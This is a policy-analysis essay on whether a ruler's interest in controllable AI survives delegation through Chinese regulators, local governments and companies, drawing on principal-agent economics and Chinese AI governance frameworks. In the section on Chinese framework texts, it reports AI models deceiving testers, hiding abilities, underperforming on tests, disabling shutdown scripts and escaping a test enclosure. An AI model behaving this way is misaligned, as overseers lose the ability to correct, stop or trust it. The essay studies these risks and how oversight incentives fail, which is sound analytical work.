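# Whether a ruler's interest in controllable AI reaches the agencies and firms that build it

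## What rulers want from controllable AI and who builds it for them

Regime AI is artificial intelligence that an authoritarian state uses to govern, watch, censor or police people, whoever built it. Cameras match faces against watch lists, language models screen posts and draft official replies, and software picks out people for the police to visit. The more a ruler depends on regime AI, the more the ruler stands to lose if it breaks down or changes hands. This leads to the hopeful claim that a ruler who would lose everything if regime AI failed will make sure it is controllable.

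Autocrats have strong reasons to want AI they can control and shut off, even if they care only about staying in power. An elected leader whose government runs unreliable software may lose an election, while a deposed autocrat often faces prison, exile or death. Autocrats have always worried about the loyalty of the soldiers and police who keep them in power. If machines take over part of that work, a machine that stops following instructions is as dangerous to the ruler as soldiers who mutiny. Autocrats also expect to stay in office for decades, so a danger ten years off is still their own problem. They can order a company to change its product, or jail its founder, without asking a parliament. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, by Carnegie Endowment China specialists Sheehan and Singer (2025), describes the Communist Party's fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore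 the party's—control".

But the ruler relies on delegates to provide controllable AI. Officials choose the systems, agencies run them and companies build them, and each has its own budget, boss and plans. To conclude that a regime's AI is controllable because the ruler wants it to be, we must also assume that these delegates serve the ruler's interest, or that somebody notices when they don't. The delegation gap, which economists know as the principal-agent problem, is the difference between what the ruler wants done and what the delegate gains by doing it. This gap may be narrow for one kind of control and wide for another.

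### Three kinds of control

Controllability can mean at least three things. One is political obedience, which means the system says and does what the ruler wants and serves nobody else. A chatbot that won't discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 is obedient in this sense.

Security is a different property. A system is secure if outsiders and unauthorised insiders cannot read, steal, alter or redirect it. If a city's face-recognition network is secure, a foreign intelligence service cannot copy the database and a clerk without clearance cannot take a friend off the watch list.

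Human override is the ability of people to notice, correct, stop or retrain a system that acts against instructions. Suppose a district office gives an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on computers with little supervision) the job of clearing a backlog of complaints, and the agent starts deleting them unread. The staff have override if they can see this, halt the agent and restore the files. Specialists call the absence of override "loss of control".

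A system can have one of these and lack the others. A model might pass every censorship test and still disable the script meant to shut it down, and guarding a server well does not fix a faulty program already running on it.

Official Chinese usage blurs the three properties. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI must be "safe, reliable, and controllable" (*anquan, kekao, kekong*). The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of online content and AI services, repeated the phrase a year later in its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). *Anquan* means both safety and security, so it covers two of the three properties. "Controllable" is even broader. In Geopolitechs' commentary on the same policy, *China's first policy framework for AI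 agents*, the word also covers using domestic operating systems and open-source chips and frameworks, and not depending on foreign suppliers that could cut China off. An official who certifies a system as safe, reliable and controllable may therefore mean that it is politically acceptable, that hackers can't get in, that it runs on Chinese hardware, or that someone can turn it off, which makes it easy to deliver one of these and take credit for all four.

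### What China's leaders have said about losing control

The leadership does seem to have human override in mind as well, and its published warnings have become more specific. The first was the *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) from TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The framework said nobody could rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and competes with humans for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters dispatch in The Straits Times.

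In September 2025 the committee added a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence to this scenario and made preventing loss of control a governance principle. Sheehan and Singer point to an appendix that lists loss of control first. In it, the drafters want people to keep the final decision at critical stages of an AI system, and suggest "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, writing on the CAC's website, called the revision a "major leap". According to China Daily's summary of the commentary, the aim had moved from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

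Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) appeared less than nine weeks later. Its principle 1.5 reproduces that passage of the speech almost word for word, with the same systems in the same order and the same ending about human control. The preface also picks up the four questions Xi asked his audience. A leader's wording can evidently reach a standards committee within one summer, although copying a sentence is about the easiest form of compliance.

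The drafters did add substance of their own. The risks they list as inherent in models include taking system permissions without authorisation, deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing users' instructions. In a box, they cite industry reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, underperformed on purpose once they recognised a test, and broke out of an isolated test environment into real systems. In the preface, they warn that AI already shows signs of improving itself, and that its speed and direction might exceed what humans can foresee and control. The same catalogue of risks covers the other two kinds of control, under the theft of model weights (a model's trained parameters) and the output of illegal information.

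Some of this is diplomacy, since Xi was speaking to foreign guests and the frameworks come with English translations. But Sheehan and Singer judge that the 2025 version was written mainly for domestic readers. The CAC released it at its domestic Cybersecurity Week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first version had already led to Chinese technical standards. They also judge that Beijing gives development more weight than risk, in rhetoric and in practice. The 2026 text supports this judgment, as TC260 calls innovation and development the "first priority" in it.

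Many in China doubt the danger itself. Policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts find American scenarios of runaway agents overdrawn, because people can always cap an agent's computing power, credit and permissions, or shut it down. That confidence is hard to reconcile with the committee's own box on disabled shutdown scripts. Beijing also can't treat the problem as purely American. The Straits Times noted that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a test enclosure at Britain's AI Security Institute.

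Still, the first half of the argument from self-interest, that rulers want AI they can control, looks sound for China. Its leaders want humans to be able to override AI, though they also want rapid adoption, probably more.

### What binds anyone

None of the three frameworks is law. Wen Yuheng, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the third is not mandatory but gives regulators a benchmark they may follow. This matters in China because guidance there can quickly become binding standards. Xi's speech has no legal force either, though few officials would want to contradict it.

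The May 8, 2026 guidelines on AI agents come closer to an instruction. The CAC issued them with the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026)). The text, as translated by Geopolitechs, includes all three kinds of control. Agents must conform to "mainstream societal values", which is a demand for political obedience. Developers should guard against data poisoning, algorithm tampering and "loss of operational control". The guidelines also divide decisions into those only the user may take, those that need the user's authorisation and those the agent may take alone, with the user keeping the final say over the last group.

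The user therefore has the final say. In a police bureau the user is a police officer. If the officer can overrule the machine, there is human override, even if the ruler would disapprove of how the officer uses it.

Reuters reported that the guidelines require developers to get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour. The translated passage is weaker. It calls for the development of tools, under the heading of technical foundations, and sets no deadline or penalty. Regulators are to be stricter with sensitive sectors and key industries, where they will decide which uses to permit and apply filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, the three agencies rely on self-assessment, reporting and platform rules. The lawyer Wang Xinrui, in a digest of Caixin's coverage titled *standardising application and innovative development of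 AI agents*, reads the document as a set of rules for governments, public institutions, state-owned firms and large platforms that are running pilots, with legislation to follow. The Party and the cabinet issued further guidelines in October 2026.

China backs political obedience in AI with binding law, but its provisions for human override are mostly advisory. Companies must register public AI services with the CAC and label what their models generate. In April 2026 the CAC had local authorities sanction several popular apps over missing labels, and since January the amended Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) for serious violations, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills 2026). Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main motive for China's binding AI rules.

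### From the Party leadership to the companies

Between Xi's wish and a working system stand several layers of delegates.

| Layer | Who | Part in regime AI |
|---|---|---|
| Party leadership | Xi, the Politburo, the Party's cyberspace commission | Sets aims, appoints and removes senior officials |
| Central regulators | CAC, state planning agency, industry ministry | Write rules, standards and adoption policy |
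| Security ministries | Public Security (police), State Security (intelligence) | Direct policing and counter-espionage, use AI for both |
| Local governments | Provinces, cities, counties and their police bureaus | Buy systems and run them day to day |
| Companies | Surveillance contractors, model developers | Build, train and maintain the systems |

The layers overlap. The CAC is a state regulator and also, under another name, the office of the Party's cyberspace commission. A city's police answer to both the city's Party leaders and the ministry in Beijing. Some of the companies at the bottom also help write the standards set at the top. Alibaba and Huawei appear in the acknowledgements of the 2025 framework, and the official notice of its successor, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), includes industry among the drafters.

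Concerns also differ between the layers. On September 13, 2026, the day before the third framework came out, the State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, warned in a government outlet that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. His concern was security, which is natural for the head of an intelligence service.

Local governments have considerable discretion over how they adopt AI. In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the planning agency published *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which covers government use of AI for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that translated the document, notes in its summary, *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence*, that the two agencies urge lower-level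 governments to use the same systems as their superiors, but do not explain how to choose a model or recommend a supplier. Provinces and cities also compete for AI talent and investment. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) sums up the division of labour with an official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show.

When a neighbourhood worker in Wuhan's Qiaokou district enters a resident's complaint, an agent from the search company Baidu drafts the reply, classifies the case and assigns it to someone (Zhou, Wang and Li 2026, *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业*). The article, which the CAC reposted, lists agents running out of control among the risks that still hold back wider use.

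Three companies come up repeatedly in accounts of Chinese regime AI. All are commercial champions, firms that sell on the market and that the state favours and relies on.

Researchers from the Chinese University of Hong Kong founded SenseTime in 2014. The company became known for facial recognition and sold image-analysis systems to Chinese police forces. The United States put it on an export blacklist in October 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. It has since moved heavily into generative AI.

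iFlytek, of Hefei, is China's best-known speech-recognition company and sells to schools, hospitals, courts and police. It went onto the same American blacklist on the same day, and now trains large language models of its own.

The hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, which develops large language models, in Hangzhou in 2023. The company became world-famous with its R1 model in January 2025. It publishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so neither the company nor the Party can recall a copy once someone has downloaded it.

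Under the third framework, companies like these carry the main responsibility for safety and must build it into every stage from design to retirement, while government concentrates on rules, standards and monitoring, according to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Officials plan to check on them by combining the companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told the broadcaster that regular professional testing was still missing and urgently needed. He said it should cover contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

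## How an incentive can weaken when it is delegated

Suppose a ruler orders an agency to make sure people can always switch off its AI, and the agency hires a company to build the system. The company's engineers decide how thoroughly to test the off switch, and the ruler will never know whether they ran ten tests or a thousand. Economists call this hidden effort. A second problem, hidden information, arises if a test fails and the engineers know that the system sometimes ignores a stop command, but nobody above them does.

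Delegation would not weaken the ruler's incentive if the engineers wanted exactly what the ruler wants. The Nobel Prize (2016) explanation of this problem for the general public uses the example of insurance. An insurer could safely offer everyone full cover if people stayed just as careful after buying it. It could also do so if it could see every careless act and refuse to pay for the resulting losses. The problem arises only when the two sides' interests conflict and one cannot fully observe what the other does.

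A ruler who can't observe how hard engineers work can punish them when something goes wrong. This gives the engineers a reason to run more tests, but also a reason not to report the ones that fail. Punishment meant to address hidden effort can therefore make the problem of hidden information worse.

### Why autocrats find delegation hard

According to Yang (2024), in *China*, a survey of the country's political economy, autocrats face two handicaps in delegating that other governments don't. One is that nobody can hold an autocrat to a promise. Generals who put down a protest may lose their privileges once it is over, and an entrepreneur who builds a successful company may lose it to the state. Officials and firms therefore hold back effort that would be rewarded only later. Work on controllability often requires this kind of effort. An official who delays a popular AI system to repair its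 off switch gives up credit now and may never be rewarded for the repair.

Autocrats are also short of information. Democratic governments learn what is going wrong from elections, newspapers and independent groups, and an autocrat who suppresses these sources loses that knowledge. Local officials know more about their districts than the autocrat does, but they have little reason to report the truth.

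China's leaders partly got around both problems by rewarding economic growth, which they could measure. Party secretaries of prefectures, the level between province and county, compete for promotion with their peers in the same province, and those with faster growth are more likely to win. No Party rule prescribes this contest, but officials came to expect it, and that expectation made up for the missing promise. The leaders didn't need to know how a prefecture had grown, as long as growth was what they wanted and the figures were roughly right. They later added a veto, so that an official who lets protests pass a certain threshold is not promoted, however well the local economy does.

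Yang notes that each added criterion makes officials divide their attention and makes it harder to judge their effort from results. The promotion contest has also weakened since 2012, when Xi began an anti-corruption campaign. Loyal implementation of central policy now predicts promotion much better than it used to. This could strengthen or weaken human control of AI, since a loyal official will carry out an order to adopt AI systems fast as readily as an order to keep them under human control.

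### Measured and unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analyzed what happens when a delegate has several jobs and the boss can measure only some of them. Earlier models mostly treated work as a single task, in which case a bigger bonus leads to more of it. With several tasks, a bonus also affects how people divide their attention. Teachers who earn more when their pupils do well in tests may spend less time on curiosity or clear writing. Workers on piece rates may produce more goods but wear out the machines. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

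Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine a homeowner who hires a builder and can measure only whether the builder finishes on time. The homeowner also needs care and attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. If time spent on one takes time from the other, any bonus for speed will draw all the builder's effort to speed, so the homeowner should pay a flat fee. This works if, as they reasonably assume, most people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't much mind which part of it they do.

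An autocrat who would lose everything if AI escaped human control is in the homeowner's position. On this reasoning, the more a ruler fears losing control of AI, the less the ruler should reward officials for rolling it out quickly. A ruler who still rewards fast rollout heavily may think that control isn't essential, that someone can measure it, or that good engineering produces it without extra effort. The ruler may also be making a mistake.

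### A worked example

The weights in this example are invented to show a pattern. A delegate chooses how much visible output to produce, *a*, and how much effort to put into control, *s*. Visible output might be the number of AI systems installed, and control effort the hours spent testing whether staff can stop them. The delegate gains *p* for each unit of output and *q* for each unit of control effort. We can think of *q* as the punishment for losing control, multiplied by how much a unit of effort lowers the chance of being punished. So *q* can be small even when the punishment is severe, if the delegate doubts that anything will go wrong or that anyone will trace the failure to them.

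Effort is tiring, and the delegate chooses *a* and *s* to maximise

pa + qs − [½(a² + s²) + γas]

The bracket is the cost of effort. When γ (gamma) is positive, doing more of one job makes the other harder, as when shutdown tests delay a launch. When γ is negative, doing more of one job makes the other easier.

The delegate adds effort to each job until the last unit costs as much as it brings in. For output this means p = a + γs, and for control q = s + γa. Putting the first equation into the second gives

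s = (q − γp)/(1 − γ²)

If q is below γp the formula gives a negative number, and since nobody can do less than no testing, control effort is zero.

| Case | γ | p | q | Output *a* | Control effort *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Higher reward for output | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Ruler's own weight on control | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| After one layer of delegation | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
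| After two layers | 0.5 | 1 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Control helps output | −0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.73 | 1.47 |
| The same, with a higher reward for output | −0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.00 | 1.60 |

Between the first and second rows, the ruler raises the reward for output by a fifth and leaves the penalty for losing control unchanged, and control effort falls to zero. The ruler could still sincerely say that the safety rules are as strict as ever.

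The next three rows add layers of delegation. The ruler puts a weight of 1 on control, and each layer puts 70% as much weight on it as the layer above. The ministry, with a weight of 0.7, still does some control work. The city bureau below it does none, although its weight of 0.49 is about half the ruler's.

This collapse depends on the assumption that the reward for output reaches the bottom undiminished. If that reward also shrank by 30% at each layer, control effort would be 0.33 after two layers and would never reach zero, however long the chain. The assumption seems fair for output that anyone can count, such as installed systems or completed cases, because each boss can check the figure and pass it up. It is less fair where the ruler's wish for rapid adoption also weakens on the way down.

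When γ is −0.5, raising the reward for output instead increases control effort, from 1.47 to 1.60. Even a delegate who cares nothing about losing control (q = 0, with p = 1) would choose a control effort of 0.67, because control helps sell the product. For example, an office will want its money back if it finds that the agent from the previous section has deleted its complaints unread, so the supplier has a commercial reason to let staff see what the agent is doing and undo it.

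### What a ruler can do about the gap

The obvious remedy is to reward output less. After two layers, cutting *p* from 1 to 0.6 raises control effort from zero to 0.25 but lowers output from 1 to 0.47. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for output when the boss can't measure the other task at all. If we leave out the cost of making people bear risk, this bonus equals the value of output to the boss minus γ times the value of the other task. So if γ is 0.5, a ruler who values control as much as output should cut the bonus for output by half, although this works against rapid adoption.

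Splitting the job reduces output less. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that bosses should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, and offer strong bonuses only to the first person. In an AI company, this would mean a separate testing team on flat salaries that don't depend on the launch date. A boss who can't measure good work well enough to reward it can also forbid the activities that compete with it, which may be why bureaucracies have so many rules.

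An agent's incentive to look after an asset also depends on whether it owns the asset. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of identical company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a strong reward for sales does less harm with franchisees because they own the long-term value of their restaurant and will look after it anyway. By analogy, a company that owns a model and wants to keep selling it has some reason to care about faults that would ruin its reputation. A bureau that only uses the model has less to lose, and may have no engineers who could find the faults.

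### A test in Chinese factories

Economists have tested the theory, though not on AI. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 126 workers at five firms in Fujian who made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The researchers offered a quantity bonus worth about 40% of base pay and secretly hired inspectors to check the quality of each worker's products. Hourly output rose by 25.6% and the defect rate by 61.3%.

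Nearly all of this came from workers who were normally paid a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 50.1% and their defect rate by 97.2%. Workers already on piece rates produced only 4.9% more, with no statistically significant change in quality. Hong and colleagues think these workers were already producing close to their maximum. Officials and police officers mostly draw salaries, so they look more like the flat-wage workers, and a new bonus for adopting AI might change their behaviour a lot.

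Several earlier field experiments found no loss of quality when employers paid for quantity. Hong and colleagues point out that in most of the earlier studies, workers knew their employer could see the quality of their work, even if it didn't affect their pay, and expected to keep working there. If that explains the difference in results, a ruler may not need to pay delegates specifically to make AI controllable. It might be enough for them to believe that someone competent will inspect their work, though this is easier to achieve with a clock than with a language model.

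### What to expect for each kind of control

For political obedience, *q* should stay high at every level of delegation. Anyone can ask a chatbot about Tiananmen Square and take a screenshot of the answer, so a regulator in Beijing can see a failure as easily as the company's own staff can. The promotion veto for protests works for a similar reason, because protests are hard to hide. We should expect companies to work hard to make their models obedient, even when this slows them down, and some to imitate the teacher in Greenville by training their models on the questions they think regulators will ask.

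Security should be more uneven. A supplier has a commercial reason to stop attacks that take the system offline, because customers notice them. It has less reason to stop a thief from quietly copying a database, because the system keeps working and the theft may never be discovered. Limits on insiders have the worst prospects, because an officer who likes being able to look up a neighbour or a business rival loses something when access becomes stricter. So *q* may be negative for the people who run the system.

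The incentive to maintain human override probably differs between common and rare failures. Companies are likely to fix everyday faults, such as an agent that misfiles documents or can't undo an action, because doing so improves the product. They have much less reason to look for rare failures, such as a model that behaves well in tests but ignores a stop command six months later. Searching for these takes time before launch, and finding one is bad news for everyone involved. The ruler cares most about these rare failures, but I expect delegates to put the least effort into finding them.

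It is important to say in advance what would show these expectations to be wrong, because anyone can explain any result by choosing the sign of γ afterwards. Suppose that shutdown tests delay launches, and a province doubles its bonus for adopting AI while leaving its safety rules and inspections unchanged. If its agencies go on testing as much as before, the theory has failed there. It would also count against the theory if county offices tested as thoroughly as ministries without anybody checking, or if companies regularly gave up sales to fix rare faults that no customer or regulator would have found. Safety documents would be weak evidence, since they are themselves visible output. Staff time, delayed launches and the results of surprise inspections would be better evidence.

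### Why dictators choose incompetent deputies

The discussion so far has assumed that the ruler wants competent delegates and has trouble motivating them, but some rulers choose incompetent ones. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained why in "Dictators and Their Viziers" (2011). *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, by the political scientist Scott Gehlbach, calls theirs the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), by one of the two economists, calls it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often useless for precise forecasts.

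*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a more general version of the mechanism. A ruler can't tell whether they are vulnerable to an opponent. A safe policy protects the ruler in either case but requires a large sacrifice. A risky policy requires none, but a vulnerable ruler who chooses it will lose power. The ruler therefore appoints a deputy to find out whether the threat is real. A competent deputy usually gets the answer right, while an incompetent one does little better than chance.

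A deputy who sees no danger to the ruler says so. One who sees danger can either warn the ruler and collect his wage, or say that all is well and hope the ruler's opponent wins and rewards him. If he lies and the ruler survives, the ruler discovers the lie and punishes him.

It may seem that a clever deputy would be more careful about treason. In the model he is less careful, because he can trust his own judgment. Let θ (theta) be the chance that the deputy reads the situation correctly, *v* the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, *w* the wage and π the punishment. A deputy who sees danger will betray the ruler if the opponent's reward is greater than

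w + [(1 − v)(1 − θ)/(vθ)] × (w + π)

With the invented values v = 0.3, w = 1 and π = 4 again, a deputy who is right 90% of the time and sees danger can be 79% sure that the ruler is vulnerable, and he will betray the ruler for any reward above 2.3. A deputy who is right only 60% of the time is just 39% sure after the same warning. His poorer information makes him more loyal, because he would probably face an angry ruler if he switched sides, and the opponent would have to offer him at least 8.8.

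The ruler doesn't know what the opponent is offering, but understands the trade-off. A ruler who expects to be killed after losing power will choose a less competent deputy, and accept worse advice, than one who could retire peacefully. But when the safe policy is very expensive, rulers choose more competent deputies, who save them from taking precautions they don't need.

### How repression leads to worse advice

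In the 2026 model, rulers also decide whether to execute their defeated opponents. Executions make a challenge less likely in the next period. But a successor has good reason to fear a comeback by a ruler known for killing opponents, so a ruler who has executed others can expect to be executed too. With more to lose, the ruler appoints loyal but less competent people, who are more likely to miss a fatal mistake. Egorov and Sonin call the result a "degenerate autocracy". Their main example is Vladimir Putin, who promoted old personal connections, including as many as seven former bodyguards, and ignored the experts who advised against invading Ukraine.

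The decline isn't inevitable. Rulers who expect mercy may show it, and under some conditions the model allows a stable autocracy with no repression and better deputies. In nineteenth-century Mexico, 17 of 54 leaders held the office more than once. Egorov and Sonin mention Francisco Franco, who brought in capable economic reformers late in his rule, though only after repression in Spain had fallen sharply. A ruler can also appoint two deputies. Each then has to worry that the other will tell the truth, so the ruler can risk choosing abler people.

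Gehlbach describes a rival model, which he is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the deputy may seize power. In this model, the choice of deputy depends largely on the ruler's ability. Inept rulers such as Idi Amin go without a regular deputy, most rulers choose a mediocre one, and a very capable ruler like Kemal Atatürk can work with a brilliant one. So a ruler with a loyal but mediocre deputy isn't necessarily frightened or repressive.

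### Who ends up in charge of AI

The vizier model suggests that an insecure ruler will hesitate to put the best AI expert in charge, because the person who best understands the surveillance network also knows best where its blind spots are and when an opponent could exploit them. A loyal Party official with little technical knowledge is safer. Such an official can probably enforce political obedience, since recognizing a chatbot's forbidden answer takes no engineering knowledge, but judging whether people can still stop a model that hides its abilities is much harder. An overseer who can't tell a real shutdown test from a staged one also lowers *q* for everybody further down, because neglect is less likely to be discovered.

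In the 2026 model, among rulers who repress, more effective repression leads to less competent deputies. If AI makes repression more effective, a regime could come to depend more heavily on AI while the people overseeing the AI become less competent. Egorov and Sonin don't discuss AI, so this is an extrapolation from a very simple model.

The analogy works best for security. A foreign intelligence service would pay well for a back door into a police database, and a skilled engineer is better able than a less skilled one to provide it without getting caught. The analogy is much weaker for human override. A deputy in the model betrays the ruler because somebody will reward him, but a rival has no use for an AI that ignores everyone's instructions. An engineer who allows this failure is more likely to be lazy, rushed or afraid to speak up than treacherous, and replacing him with someone less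 able would make the failure more likely.

AI engineers also differ from viziers in that they can work elsewhere. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) links the trade-off between loyalty and competence to what subordinates could do elsewhere. A good machine-learning researcher can find work under almost any government, or abroad, and so has less to lose than a Party official if the ruler falls. Rulers might therefore distrust such researchers even when nobody is trying to bribe them.

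Still, even a frightened ruler has some use for competent engineers, who can recognise a false alarm. Shutting down a city's cameras or a ministry's software whenever someone suspects a fault would be very expensive, and in Egorov and Sonin's model, expensive precautions are a reason to appoint competent people.

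## Local officials: adoption targets against security warnings

Most of the officials who decide how China's government uses AI work in provinces, cities and districts, and will never meet the country's ruler. The Party committee one level above them decides whether to promote them. A district head in Shenzhen therefore has to impress the city's leaders first, and learns through them much of what Beijing wants.

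### How officials earn promotion

Since 2012, economic growth has counted for less in promotions and loyal implementation of central policy has counted for more, but superiors still need results they can see. The legal scholars Cheng and Lim (2025) write in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path* that superiors judge local officials on whether they follow central directives and on measurable development, such as economic growth and better technology. In their account, a policy that brings AI into local companies helps an official on both counts.

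Local governments also compete for national titles such as "AI pilot zone", which can bring more regulatory freedom and sometimes money. Guizhou, a southwestern province with cool weather and steady hydropower, began developing cloud computing in 2011 and became China's first big-data pilot zone in 2014. By 2021 it was a major hub in the national plan to move computing west.

Whether adopting AI wins promotions is less certain. Cheng and Lim take their account of the evaluation system from a 2009 book by the political scientist Pierre Landry, which predates Xi's rule, and they offer no promotion records showing that AI has made a difference since.

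Local officials seem to believe that promoting AI matters. In Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*, from March 2026, an anonymous official in an eastern province describes a city AI task force with nine working groups, staffed by people on loan from other departments. Her province has little AI industry, so the only realistic course is to find more places to use AI. She said officials have to keep talking about it, or they "may appear to lag behind". This is only one interview, but that worry would explain why a city with few AI engineers sets up nine working groups.

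### What Beijing asked them to deliver

In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, set adoption targets under its "Artificial Intelligence+" initiative, usually called AI Plus. New smart devices and AI agents should reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The natural reading is the share of the country using them, but the State Council didn't define the term, which leaves local officials some freedom in how they count.

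The part on security sets no numerical targets or deadlines. In it, the State Council calls for systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and for AI applications to be "compliant, transparent, and trustworthy". The State Council also promised better arrangements for tolerating trial and error. In the terms of the multitask model, Beijing set a measurable target for output but not for control.

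Some local targets are more demanding than a count of installations. The Shenzhen government's *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第四批）* lists 50 uses for AI in public administration. One is an assistant for government services, which the city wants to answer correctly more than 90% of the time and to get good reviews from more than 90% of users. An assistant that often invented rules would miss the accuracy target. But people applying for a permit can't tell whether staff could stop the system if it went wrong, so their reviews are weak evidence about human override.

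### The rush to DeepSeek

Local governments' response to OpenClaw had a precedent in early 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. They raced to use DeepSeek to draft documents, analyse data, answer the public and even draw up policies, according to Nikkei Asia. The magazine Digital Economy (2025) presented DeepSeek as overcoming the technical barriers to digital government. Futian, a district in central Shenzhen, built an "AI Digital Employee" on DeepSeek.

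The anonymous official's government had pushed DeepSeek frantically, but a year later she and her colleagues mostly used Doubao, a model from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, which they found better for daily work. Offices evidently drop tools that don't help them, though she didn't mention safety as a reason for switching.

In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the planning agency issued guidelines on large models in government. They told counties and lower levels to share their superiors' systems instead of building their own, and warned against blindly pursuing technological leadership, building redundant systems and forcing staff to use them.

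The two agencies called such habits "digital formalism" and referred officials to *关于防治“指尖上的形式主义”的若干意见*, rules that the Party's cyberspace commission had issued in December 2023. The rules dealt with "formalism at the fingertips", meaning the government apps, official accounts and chat groups that were adding to junior staff's workload. So the central authorities already knew that local officials might adopt technology for show.

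The 2025 guidelines also cover control. Under them, models should assist officials, who review the output of public services where appropriate. Before launch, departments should test algorithms, generated content and settings, and check for vulnerabilities. Afterwards they should audit the logs and have an emergency plan. But the agencies named no penalty for skipping the tests, and they described the document as a "work orientation and basic reference". They also suggested paying suppliers according to usage, which gives suppliers a reason to encourage officials to use their systems more.

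The same guidelines encouraged departments to experiment with AI agents. By December, Peking University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, had reported in *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025) that government AI agents were moving from proof of concept to large-scale use.

### OpenClaw in March 2026

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent created by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in November 2025. Its logo is a red lobster, so people in China refer to using it as "raising lobsters".

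According to China Daily, OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, unlike a chatbot in a browser, and can take over the keyboard and mouse and call operating system functions. It can change files and run commands while the user is away. A content director at a Chinese technology company told Nikkei Asia that he asked it on his way home from work to find a way to make money from WeChat articles, and that a ten-page manual was on his screen when he arrived. The agent needs much of the user's access to do such things, and anyone who hijacks it gets that access too.

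Longgang, another Shenzhen district, published draft subsidies on March 7, and the high-tech zone in Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, followed on March 9, according to Caixin's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI-Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026). Changshu and Hefei's high-tech zone did the same within days. Several of the drafts also support "one-person companies", in which one founder uses AI for work that would otherwise need employees.

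| Place | Largest sum on offer | Help for companies that use agents |
|---|---|---|
| Longgang, Shenzhen | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in equity for a start-up | Up to 40% of project costs, at most 2 million yuan a year |
| Wuxi high-tech zone | 5 million yuan for key technologies such as robots | 20% of purchases for selected projects, at most 2 million yuan |
| Changshu | 6 million yuan for one-person companies in talent programmes | Up to 30% of project costs for work with manufacturers, at most 1 million yuan a year |
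| Hefei high-tech zone | 10 million yuan | Vouchers for computing power |

The amounts for Wuxi and Changshu come from a Xinhua digest. The full text of the Shenzhen draft, the Longgang District government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*, has ten measures. Longgang would pay up to 2 million yuan to people who contribute important code or build certain OpenClaw applications. It would cover 30% of the price of a "lobster box", a storage device with AI ready to run. It would also open public data on transport, health care and city management. Officials would first remove sensitive details from the data, which is the only security safeguard in the draft.

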